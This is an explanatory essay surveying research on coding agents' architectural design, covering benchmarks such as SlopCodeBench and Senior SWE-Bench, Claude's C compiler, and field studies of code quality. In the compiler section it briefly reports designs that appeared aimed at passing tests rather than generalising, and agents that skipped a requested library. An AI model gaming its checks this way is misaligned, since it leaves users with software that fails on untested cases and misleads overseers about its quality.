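The same three researchers had earlier let a model design whole systems. For Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025), in *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, the model followed Attribute-Driven Design, a method for deriving a system's structure from its "drivers", meaning the features, quality attributes and constraints that matter most. It has seven steps:

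1. Review the drivers and their priorities. Each quality attribute should come with a number, such as how many people must be able to buy tickets at once.
2. Pick the drivers to deal with in this round.
3. Pick the part of the system to refine. For a new system, this is the whole system.
4. Choose design concepts that could satisfy the drivers, such as known patterns or existing frameworks.
5. Turn the concepts into actual components, give each one its responsibilities and define how they communicate.
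6. Sketch the result and record the decisions.
7. Check whether the round has met its goal, and go back to step 2 if more rounds are needed.

Steps 4 and 5 are the hard ones because there are many patterns and products to choose from and many ways to apply each.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a code editor and gave it a written description of the method, because models tended to make up the steps when asked to recall them. The model was supposed to stop after every step for a person's approval, but the person approved nearly everything because the researchers wanted to see what the model would do if left mostly alone. Each design took a couple of hours.

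One task was to design a hotel pricing system. A textbook by Cervantes and Kazman contains a design for this system from a real project, and the model's design was broadly similar. Both designs divided the system into small independent services and separated the code that changes prices from the code that looks them up. The researchers point out that these choices are very common today, so the agreement is only modest evidence of good judgement.

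The other task was a service for selling event tickets. The researchers had written its requirements for teaching, so the model couldn't have seen them in training, though it may have seen designs for similar services. Two experienced architects spent an hour and a half reviewing the model's design and judged whether it satisfied eight of the drivers.

| Driver | Architect 1 | Architect 2 |
|---|---|---|
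| Selecting tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Processing payments | Yes | Yes |
| Logging in | Partly | Yes |
| Confirming orders | Partly | Partly |
| Generating tickets | Partly | Partly |
| Delivering tickets | Partly | Partly |
| Coping with many buyers at once | Partly | Partly |
| Recovering from a failure | No | No |

The last two rows are the only quality attributes in the table, and neither architect thought the design fully satisfied either of them. For recovery, the model put a "recovery manager" inside individual services, and one diagram showed the payment service's manager switching traffic to a backup region. The architects objected that recovery concerns the whole system and shouldn't be handled by a component inside one service. If the payment service moved to the backup region and the ticket service did not, customers might pay for tickets that never arrived. The payment service's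 recovery manager also appeared nowhere else in the document.

Several features had a less serious fault. The diagrams showed tickets being generated and delivered when the user acted on screen, although both steps should start automatically once the order has gone through.

The researchers also stepped in a few times during the design. The model proposed a service mesh, an extra layer of software that manages the traffic between services, but extended the system's existing gateway instead when they questioned whether the mesh was worth the complexity. It also changed to a different style of internal structure partway through, and changed back when they mentioned it. So the model could often produce the better design, but only after somebody had asked the right question. Even these corrections aren't very reassuring, because a mistaken objection from a shop owner might have changed the design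 just as easily.

Both architects said the document impressed them, and the researchers found it more thorough than many they had seen in industry. That thoroughness could mislead non-experts, who would struggle to notice a gap in the recovery plan of a long, well-organised document.

Two reviewers from one company can't establish much, and the model dates from early 2025. In *Better Together*, a fuller version of the work, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) used a team of four professional architects and concluded that the designs satisfy the drivers, where the earlier version had said "partially". They still think people need to guide the most critical and nuanced decisions.

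Experts who guide the decisions can also be influenced by the model. Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* that professionals scrutinised a model's answers and often gained insights from them, but sometimes settled on an early idea and explored fewer alternatives.

### Giving the model an architecture

If models do better with an expert's guidance, the expert could write down the architecture and leave the rest to the agent. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested this approach on a small task-management program. The program has separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications, and a router that receives web requests. Each service owns its data, and no service may call another directly. They communicate through an "event bus", where one service posts messages and any other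 can subscribe to them.

The rules of this architecture are harder to follow than they sound. When someone comments on a task, the person assigned to it should be notified, but the comment service has no record of who that is and isn't allowed to call the task service. In some of the best programs, the router looked up the person and passed the name along with the comment, while some others broke the rule.

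Canedo described the same architecture in five formats:

- ordinary prose
- diagrams with a numbered list of rules and three decision records
- OpenAPI, a standard notation for the requests a web service accepts, along with diagrams and rules
- C4, a notation that divides a system into smaller and smaller parts
- typed interfaces, which are declarations in the programming language TypeScript of what each service can do, with rules about which files may import which

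Six models each built the program three times from each format, making 90 trials in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every program from 1 to 10 for adherence to the architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules, without being told which format each was built from.

| Model | Lowest average | Highest average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.33 (C4) | 8.50 (diagrams) | 0.17 |
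| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 (prose) | 6.92 (diagrams) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 6.58 (OpenAPI) | 7.50 (typed interfaces) | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 (prose) | 6.83 (C4) | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 (prose) | 7.25 (OpenAPI) | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.50 (typed interfaces) | 6.92 (OpenAPI) | 2.42 |

The format made no real difference for the strongest model. Its average scores differed by 0.17 points across formats, while individual programs built from the same format differed by as much as 2.25. Canedo concludes that a structured format matters more for weaker models. The two Claude models fit this pattern well, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have almost the same spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest spread, but it would be about 1.1 without one low average. The programs behind that average got full marks in an automated check of routes and rules, so it isn't clear that they were bad.

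The most convincing result comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model. It handled a third of the specification's 25 kinds of web request when it worked from prose and all of them when it worked from typed interfaces. The interfaces are already code, so the model could fill them in one by one without first working out what the prose implied.

Canedo also had Sonnet 4.6 build the program three times from a list of features that specified no architecture. These programs averaged 5.08, compared with 8.42 for the prose specification. They worked and handled all 25 kinds of request, but they kept everything in a shared store and none had an event bus. Nearly three-quarters of the difference came from the scores for adherence and compliance, so the model mostly lost points for departing from a design it had never seen. The programs scored 96.8% on the automated check, which was much more lenient.

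The comparison shows that a strong model doesn't arrive at an expert's architecture by itself, but not that the model's own choice was worse. An engineer might well prefer the shared store for a small program that keeps all its data in memory. The scores for completeness and code quality fell by about two points each without the guidance, which is better evidence that the guidance improved the programs.

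### Why more structure can also mean more failures

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, seem to have found the opposite. They had agents build the same web service in eight frameworks, first with a free choice of structure and then with increasing requirements, including a layered architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (a library that translates between a program's objects and database rows). For the more capable combinations of model and agent program, the share of checks on the service's behaviour that passed was 30 percentage points lower with all the requirements than with a free choice of structure.

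For example, Qwen3-Coder-Next, run in a simple agent program, passed 86% of the checks when it could choose the structure freely, 66% with one requirement, 53% with two and 46% with three. MiniMax-M2.5 had the best result with all the requirements, passing 79% of the checks, but only about one in twelve of its programs passed every check.

Some requirements lowered scores more than others. On average, requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19 points, the smaller SQLite by 14, and the layered architecture by 9. Requiring a mapper on top of a database lowered them by less than 2. A program that broke a structural rule automatically scored zero, but this penalty explains little of the drop, which would have been 28 points without it. Scores fell mainly because the programs behaved incorrectly, often due to faulty database queries.

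The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Canedo described the same architecture in different ways, while Dente and colleagues kept the description of the service the same and changed how much they demanded of its structure. Canedo's scores also largely measure whether a program has the intended structure, while those in "Constraint Decay" measure whether it works. A model may need to be told about a structure to produce it, and still make more mistakes than it would with something simpler. Canedo's program also had no database, the source of most of the losses in "Constraint Decay".

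The shop's orders have to survive a restart, so it needs a database whether an expert asks for one or the agent picks it. The 30-point drop is therefore not a reason for the shop owner to leave the structure open. Some of the drop may occur only because programs without a database are easier to write. Dente and colleagues conclude that agents are reliable for quick prototypes but not yet for production systems. Their study dates from May 2026, and later models may show a smaller drop.

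An expert can plan the implementation as well as list requirements. In *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) gave a model an architecture document, which kept its code close to the design. Adding an explicit implementation plan made the code more correct and more modular. This suggests that the agent might avoid some of the failures in "Constraint Decay" if it had a plan for building the structure as well as a description of it.

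### Rules that the code already breaks

Canedo's agents started with an empty folder, so no existing code could contradict the specification. In an existing project, an agent often gets its description of the architecture from an instruction file about code written long before. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (November 2026) compares 3,602 of these files, from 3,346 open-source projects, with the code they describe.

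The files are mostly accurate about where things are. Only about 2% of their 41,090 statements that name a file or folder are wrong. The files are less accurate about which parts of the code may use which others. Of the 184 such rules that the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The true figure is probably higher, because the automated check missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that it passed.

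Many of the broken rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. One file forbids a Go library in business code that imports it in 107 places. Another bans a user-interface library, with a note that the team is removing it. The code used that library in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and 74 later, so the rule fairly described where the project was going.

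An agent could do damage if it mistakes a goal for a description of the current code. Suppose the shop's instruction file says that only the ledger may access the ledger's tables, but the old refund code still writes to them. An agent could reasonably infer that it can safely rearrange the tables as long as it updates the ledger, but this would break refunds. A new employee might make the same mistake, but would be more likely to mention the plan to a colleague who knows about the refunds. The researchers propose writing down the exceptions and the direction of change along with the rule, which requires someone who knows what the code currently does.

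Agents might also break the rules themselves. Commits (saved sets of changes) with visible traces of an agent broke a rule about 1.8 times as often as other commits. But there were only 14 confirmed violations in 7,480 commits, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How Claude's C compiler was built

A compiler is a much harder test of design than a task manager, because its parts must agree exactly and a small mistake in one can silently corrupt every program it translates. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks in early 2026, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build Linux for three processor families, and passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

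No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a file, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and then picked another task. Some had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback for the agents. He writes that the check on their work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem.

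Carlini's most useful check was GCC, a long-established C compiler. When the agents started trying to compile Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He therefore had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down from there. This let them work on different bugs in different files.

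The compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It can't produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but didn't fully succeed.

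He also made some of the main design decisions when he asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC, supported several kinds of processor and used an "SSA IR". An IR, or intermediate representation, is a simplified internal language. The compiler translates C into it, improves the program in that form, and then produces instructions for a particular processor. To support another processor, programmers mostly have to write a new final stage.

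SSA stands for static single assignment, which means that every variable in the compiler's internal language gets its value in only one place. Where the C program sets x to 1 and later adds 2 to it, the internal version sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to x₁ + 2. The compiler can then always tell which value a line refers to, which makes many improvements to the program easier. Carlini left the agents to work out how to implement SSA, but he made the decision to use it. He knew what such compilers need, and the decision affects nearly every later stage of the compiler.

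### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he reviews that compiler's code and history and finds that the design holds together across the whole system, which earlier coding tools hadn't managed. The first major commit already laid out the basic architecture, and he admired the design documents that came with the main parts.

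He also found the design very familiar. Its internal language has an instruction called GetElementPtr, which calculates where an item sits inside a larger structure, and a step called Mem2Reg moves variables from memory into SSA form. LLVM uses both names. Lattner compared the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might write early in a project.

Carlini describes the project as a clean-room implementation because the agents had no access to the internet. Lattner thinks the model had learned LLVM and GCC in training and effectively translated large parts of them into another programming language. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built a C compiler. But if he is right, some of the credit for the coherent design belongs to the people who worked out the designs of LLVM and GCC over several decades.

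Lattner learned most from the compiler's mistakes. Several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests, where a human programmer would have built something more general. He expects the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its tests, and says that its list of reported bugs appears to confirm this. The agents that rebuilt a data table but neglected the library they had been asked for made a similar mistake. The compiler had these problems even though its tests were far better than most projects will ever have; a shop owner, for example, has no equivalent of GCC to compare a new ledger with.

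### Whether models only reproduce known designs

Lattner saw nothing novel in the compiler. He infers that models are good at combining known techniques but don't invent new ones, and he thinks the solutions they produce are typical of what people have already written.

The design for the hotel pricing system also used the same popular patterns as the published design. When the researchers asked for that system three more times without the design method, every design used small services connected by messages. Two of those designs also had the service send prices to outside systems that were supposed to fetch the prices themselves, so a familiar pattern can hide a misread requirement. The SQLite-like database engine that a group of models wrote also consisted of standard textbook parts.

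But none of these projects required a new kind of design. Carlini wanted compatibility with GCC and specified the internal representation himself. A human team with the same instructions would probably have built something equally conventional, so we can't tell from the compiler whether the model was unable to invent a better architecture or just had no reason to.

The new algorithms and proofs of October and November 2026, including the "bizarre" code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, show that language models can invent things and do not only recombine what they have read. These results came from a later model than the compiler did. Lattner's reason for his claim is harder to dismiss. He says that current systems do well when success is easy to measure, and that "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". A proof is either valid or not, but engineers may need years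 to find out whether a new way of dividing up a system was a good one.

That argument isn't conclusive either. Nobody had a test for the strange code in the proof, but the model needed only a test for the finished proof. The code was good because the proof worked. Similarly, an agent could test a new architecture by building a system with it and measuring how fast the system runs, or how much code has to change when a new requirement arrives. Speed takes minutes to measure, but the effort of future changes is harder to measure because somebody has to predict which changes the owner will want.

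Models stick to established designs, which is an advantage for most software. A shop needs a ledger that accountants and future programmers will recognise, and an original one would probably be worse. But different established designs suit different circumstances. The service mesh in the ticket system was a conventional choice, and large companies have good reasons to use one, but it took someone who knew both the convention and the project to ask whether this system needed it.

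## Whether the designs hold up as software changes

A bad architectural decision mostly causes trouble when somebody wants the program to do something new. An architect reviewing a new design has to guess which changes will come later and how hard they will be. Researchers can instead ask an AI agent to make changes to its own code and see how well it does.

### A program that has to grow

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave coding agents 36 programming problems that arrive in stages, called checkpoints. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

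1. Search Python files for exact text or for patterns of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code. In a pattern such as "$X + $X", the placeholder can stand for any piece of code, but it must be the same piece both times. The pattern finds "price + price" but not "price + tax".
4. Select pieces of code by further rules, and correct them automatically.
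5. Search Go, Rust and Java files too.

The agent sees only the first checkpoint when it starts. Treating each file as a long string of characters works well for the first two checkpoints, but the third needs a parser, a component that works out the grammatical structure of code. An agent that has put all language-specific code behind a common interface can then reach the fifth checkpoint by writing three new pieces, while an agent that has scattered conditions such as "if this is a Python file" throughout the program has to find and extend each one.

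The 36 problems have three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in total. The requirements describe only what a user can observe, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. It never sees the tests or their results. At each checkpoint it receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning, and nobody cleans up the code between checkpoints. Many other benchmarks start from code that people wrote, so the agent doesn't have to build on its own early decisions.

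### Measuring structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to put new logic into an existing function instead of spreading it over several. They measure this as structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already too complex.

The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function without any branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. Every function then gets a mass:

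mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Erosion compares the functions whose complexity is above 10 with the whole program:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose an online shop's payment program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. Each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12, which makes 120 for all ten. Erosion is therefore 160/280, or about 57%.

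Now the owner wants to sell gift cards. If the agent adds them to the large function, that function grows to 121 lines with a complexity of 18. Its mass rises to 18 × 11 = 198, and erosion rises to 198/318, or 62%. If the agent writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 160/304, or 53%. Both versions could pass the same tests.

The cutoff at 10 makes the measure rather crude. Splitting the large function into two with a complexity of 9 each would reduce erosion to zero, even if the split made no sense. Erosion also leaves out how components depend on each other, which is closer to what most people mean by architecture. For example, a payment program could have zero erosion even if a dozen simple functions all wrote to the ledger's tables.

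### What happened to the agents' code

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. None met every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, met 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line program for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the function used a standard library to read the options a user types. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options in seven nearly identical pairs of branches, although a single helper function could have handled them all.

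For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, twice the 0.34 average in these projects. A project's popularity made little difference to its erosion. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects where the researchers could measure a trend, so decay is common without AI too.

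The researchers calculate that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects. That figure is less convincing because each checkpoint adds new features, while a step in a human project's history might be a one-line fix. The agents and the humans also wrote different kinds of software, and no human programmers attempted the 36 problems.

Three of the models also worked with more demanding instructions. One set told the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. Another told it to plan before writing any code. The average erosion of GPT-5.5's code fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with the first set and to 0.29 with the second. Both figures are below the human projects' average, so the finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code applies to agents told only to solve the problem.

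But the better instructions mostly lowered the starting level without slowing the decay, and quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, GPT-5.5's 13-point advantage over the human average would last for about ten more checkpoints, and a successful shop will probably need more changes than that. GPT-5.4 was an exception, since its code improved from start to finish when it had the list of things to avoid. Cleaner code also wasn't necessarily more correct. GPT-5.5 met only 9.2% of the checkpoints with the list, down from 14.8% without it.

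It is also unclear how much erosion harms an agent's later work. Erosion at one checkpoint had practically no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.018), and a slightly stronger one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). So over three to eight checkpoints, rising erosion doesn't prove that an agent is about to get stuck. A person who had to read the 240-line function might be worse off than an agent, although some people would reply that an agent can regenerate decayed code.

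### How strict the scoring is

Newer models have improved the top score only slightly. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, listed 34 runs in late November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, 16.33%, three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. The table shows some of the runs.

| Model and effort setting | Strict: all tests so far | Isolated: this checkpoint's tests | Core tests only | Erosion |
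|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |

The core tests cover what the requirements explicitly mention or show. The isolated score also includes tests of error handling and less obvious cases. The strict score also requires the program to pass every test from the earlier checkpoints.

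An early mistake can therefore make a whole run fail. Suppose the search tool reports the wrong column whenever a line contains an accented letter. If a test covers this at the first checkpoint and the agent never corrects it, the tool fails all five checkpoints, even if it is well designed. In ordinary use, a customer would report the fault and the agent could fix it, but the agents in this benchmark were never told about their mistakes.

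In most cases the agents produced what the requirements plainly asked for, so the low strict scores don't mean that they can barely extend their own programs. But a shop owner has no hidden tests either, and may not hear about a fault until it has cost somebody money. For an owner who can't check the work, the strict score is a reasonable warning about how often a program has a fault somewhere.

It is much weaker evidence about design, because later checkpoints may be harder however well the existing code is structured. To separate the effect of design from that of difficulty, researchers could give some agents a well-designed version of the program halfway through and measure how much better they do with it. Orlanski and colleagues left the agents' code in place because they wanted to see the effects accumulate, so their results don't show how many of the failures were due to earlier design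 decisions.

Some signs of quality have improved. Snorkel AI also reports verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. GPT-6 Astra's best run scored 0.158, compared with an average of 0.19 for the human projects. Higher effort settings also reduced erosion in some cases. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at extra high, though its strict score was slightly lower and each checkpoint cost about four times as much.

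### Building to a fixed target

Agents do much better when they know everything they have to build from the start. Tran, Nashold and colleagues tested this in *Vibe Code Bench* with 100 descriptions of web applications, such as a site where people post short messages, follow each other and search for users. Each description is less than a page long, avoids technical language and leaves the choice of technology to the model. The agent has up to five hours to build the application. A second agent then uses it through a browser, for example by signing up and posting a message, and checks whether each step works.

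Tran and colleagues reported in 2026 that the best model completed 58% of these tasks. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5% on 3 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.5% at an average cost of $3.23 per application. The newer grading is stricter. An application now passes a test only if every step succeeds, whereas 90% used to be enough, so progress may have been even greater than the rise from 58% to 83.5%.

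The difference between 83.5% and 16.3% can't be attributed to change requests alone, because the two benchmarks score applications differently. Vals AI averages the share of tests that each application passes, so an application that fails a few still scores well, whereas it would get zero under SlopCodeBench's strict scoring. GPT-6 Astra scores 77.5% on Vibe Code Bench and 69.4% on SlopCodeBench's core tests. These still aren't the same measure, but the closer results suggest that much of the apparent gap comes from the scoring.

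Vibe Code Bench doesn't include later requests for changes. The agent never has to add private groups to the message site, for example, and testing through a browser doesn't show how the agent organised the code. Claude's C compiler also had a fixed target, and even so, new features often broke old ones.

These results do show that agents can turn a plain description into working software, usually within an hour or so. For a small application that will never change much, that may be all the owner needs.

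### Changes that fit an existing project

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests whether agents can make changes that suit a large program. Its 100 tasks come from real changes to twelve open-source projects, mostly made by programmers with at least a hundred earlier contributions to the same project. The instructions are short and informal. In one task, the agent is asked to find out why a delay in a live database grows for hours until somebody restarts the system.

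The benchmark counts a solve as "basic" if the change passes every test of the program's behaviour, and as "tasteful" if it also meets the task's own quality criteria, avoids unnecessary code, follows the project's habits and compares reasonably well with the expert's version. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.8% basic and 39.3% tasteful solves, while GPT-6 Astra had 60.0% and 36.8%. More than a third of Opus 5.5's working changes therefore failed on quality, which an owner who only tried out the new feature wouldn't notice.

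Two language models judge the quality, and because they compare each change with the expert's version, they could penalise a good solution that differs from it. But a change needs only more than 2 points out of 5 on each scale to pass, and Snorkel AI set this threshold after comparing the models' scores with those of human reviewers. A change that fails probably has something wrong with it.

The gap between basic and tasteful solves depends on how the benchmark is run. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported that GPT-5.5 had 56.8% basic solves and only 15.9% tasteful solves in early July. Three weeks later, after changes to the judges, the number of trials and the set of tasks that counted, the same model had 52.6% and 29.5%, so the gap had shrunk from 41 percentage points to 23. It is safer to conclude that working changes often fall short on quality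 than to rely on any exact proportion.

An agent's success on one change is also a poor predictor of its success on the next. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that three leading models each solved 33 tasks tastefully in July. All three did so on only 13 tasks, while at least one did so on 55. An expert who could recognise the best of several attempts would get more from these models than a shop owner who had to accept the first one that worked.

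### What happened in established projects

Benchmarks can exaggerate decay because nobody corrects the agent as it works. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) looked at real projects instead. It compared 74 open-source Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them, following each for 13 months, from six months before adoption to six months after.

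They counted "architectural smells", patterns in the connections between parts of a program that tend to make it harder to change. One example is a circular dependency. If the shop's payment code and ledger depend on each other, a programmer can't safely change either without considering the other. Three other kinds are a component with too many connections, a component with too many responsibilities, and a component that relies on something less stable than itself.

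Projects accumulate smells as they age, even without agents, so Larsen and Moghaddam subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in projects that adopted agents over the same months. After adoption, projects grew 12.8% more in lines of code than they otherwise would have, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this isn't an improvement. If a project with 150 smells grows from 50,000 to 60,000 lines and keeps all 150, its rate falls from three per thousand lines to 2.5, though nobody has repaired anything.

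This is still evidence against the sceptics' view. If agents routinely damaged the structure of the systems they worked on, so much extra code should have brought more smells. But the data are compatible with anything from about 8% fewer smells to 11% more, and six months is a short time for architectural problems to develop. The projects were also six or seven years old on average, so people had already settled their main structure and could still reject an agent's changes. Larsen and Moghaddam say that the effect may be different in new projects, where AI shapes the architecture from the beginning. The shop owner who asks an agent for a whole system is starting such a project.

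An earlier study by He and colleagues, which Larsen and Moghaddam summarise, seems less favourable to the tools. In 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. However, the amount of code also rose by 28.6%, so warnings per line hardly increased, while complexity relative to the amount of code rose by roughly a tenth. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu extended this work to autonomous agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) and, according to Larsen and Moghaddam, found larger effects on quality.

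These findings may be compatible, since agents might write more complicated code inside each component while respecting the boundaries between components. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this but haven't tested it. This pattern would also explain why SlopCodeBench, which measures complexity inside functions, shows so much more decay than a count of bad connections between parts of a system.

### When another developer takes over

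Counting smells doesn't show whether people find the code harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested that with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI.

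Those who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 for those who received code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with AI-assisted code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The finished programs scored about the same on an automated measure of code quality, 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, and their tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

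The study found one difference of the kind that SlopCodeBench measures. Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% in the other group. But they also removed such functions more often (20% compared with 9%), so it isn't clear that the AI-assisted code was a worse starting point overall.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that AI assistance makes code much harder for other people to maintain, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With 75 participants, it had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the task times are their own estimates.

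The trial took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, and participants mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Borg and colleagues saw no one hand the whole task to an agent. One participant with 30 years of experience said the AI sometimes gave "hacky answers", and that their experience was important for spotting poor code and dead ends. After correcting the AI, the participant hardly had to change the code by hand.

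The task also left little room for architectural mistakes, because the recipe application already had its structure and participants only had to add to its search function. None had to make a choice like the one between a queue and a direct call to the ledger, so the trial couldn't show how much trouble a bad choice of that kind would cause the next developer.

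## Whether generated code can be treated as replaceable output

Decay matters only to people who keep their code, and some heavy users of coding agents don't plan to keep theirs. In the February 2025 post that introduced vibe coding, which Willison quotes, Karpathy called the practice "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". By December, he had built entire apps just to find one bug, and in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described code as "free, ephemeral, malleable, discardable after single use".

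He doesn't recommend this for everything. According to a summary of one of his 2026 talks reproduced by MarketNews, vibe coding is fine for prototypes and personal tools, but serious teams need to inspect what agents write. His example is an agent that matched purchases to user accounts by email address. Anyone who paid with one address and logged in with another could have lost what they bought.

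Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, goes further. He gave an interview titled "I ship code I don't read", and he made more than 6,600 commits in January 2026, according to Mofibo's *The creator of Clawd*. But a summary of his essay *Shipping at Inference-Speed* says he still concentrates on architecture and design. Unlike the shop owner, he has the expertise to judge the design, even though he has stopped reading the code.

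### The comparison with compilers

Hardly anyone reads the processor instructions that a compiler produces. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, argues that a language model is also a compiler, translating English into a programming language. Das (2025) adds that early compilers also produced bad code and met with distrust, then improved. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits recalls repeatedly hearing the same comparison at a conference from people who expected developers to stop looking at code altogether.

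The usual objection to treating generated code as replaceable is that a compiler gives the same output every time and a model doesn't. A model picks each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the way the hardware schedules its work can change the result, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). The differences are often trivial. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave six different answers to one prompt in 50 runs at temperature zero, but they differed only in details such as variable names and spacing. Agents' results on whole tasks vary more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 agent runs in which success rates based on a single run differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

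Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, thinks this objection misses the point. A compiler that chose at random which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value would produce a different file every time, but every file would still do what the programmer had written. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would be no more trustworthy than one whose answers varied.

For Vando, the important difference is that a programming language has a defined meaning. The Java specification defines each construct in 892 pages, and if a program behaves otherwise, the compiler has a bug that someone can fix. An English request has no such definition. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to "refund anyone who returns something within 30 days". On 1 March a customer orders two $20 mugs, with the second at half price, and pays $30. The mugs arrive on 5 March, and the customer returns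 one on 2 April.

| Program | When the 30 days start | How it values one returned mug | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the day of the order | The return is too late | Nothing |
| B | On the day of delivery | Half of what the customer paid | $15 |
| C | On the day of delivery | The amount paid, less the full price of the mug the customer kept | $10 |

All three programs satisfy the request and would refund $30 to a customer who sent both mugs back the day after they arrived. A compiler never has to choose when the 30 days begin, because the Java code it receives already specifies that.

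A precise request doesn't fully solve the problem. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. All three wrote the obvious translation, and none mentioned that the two languages handle large numbers differently. C doesn't define what happens when the result is too large for the space reserved for it, while Python uses more space. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the code it translates. The models' translations did so for ordinary numbers but replaced an undefined case with a defined one. Doing better would have required knowing what the original programmer expected to happen in that case.

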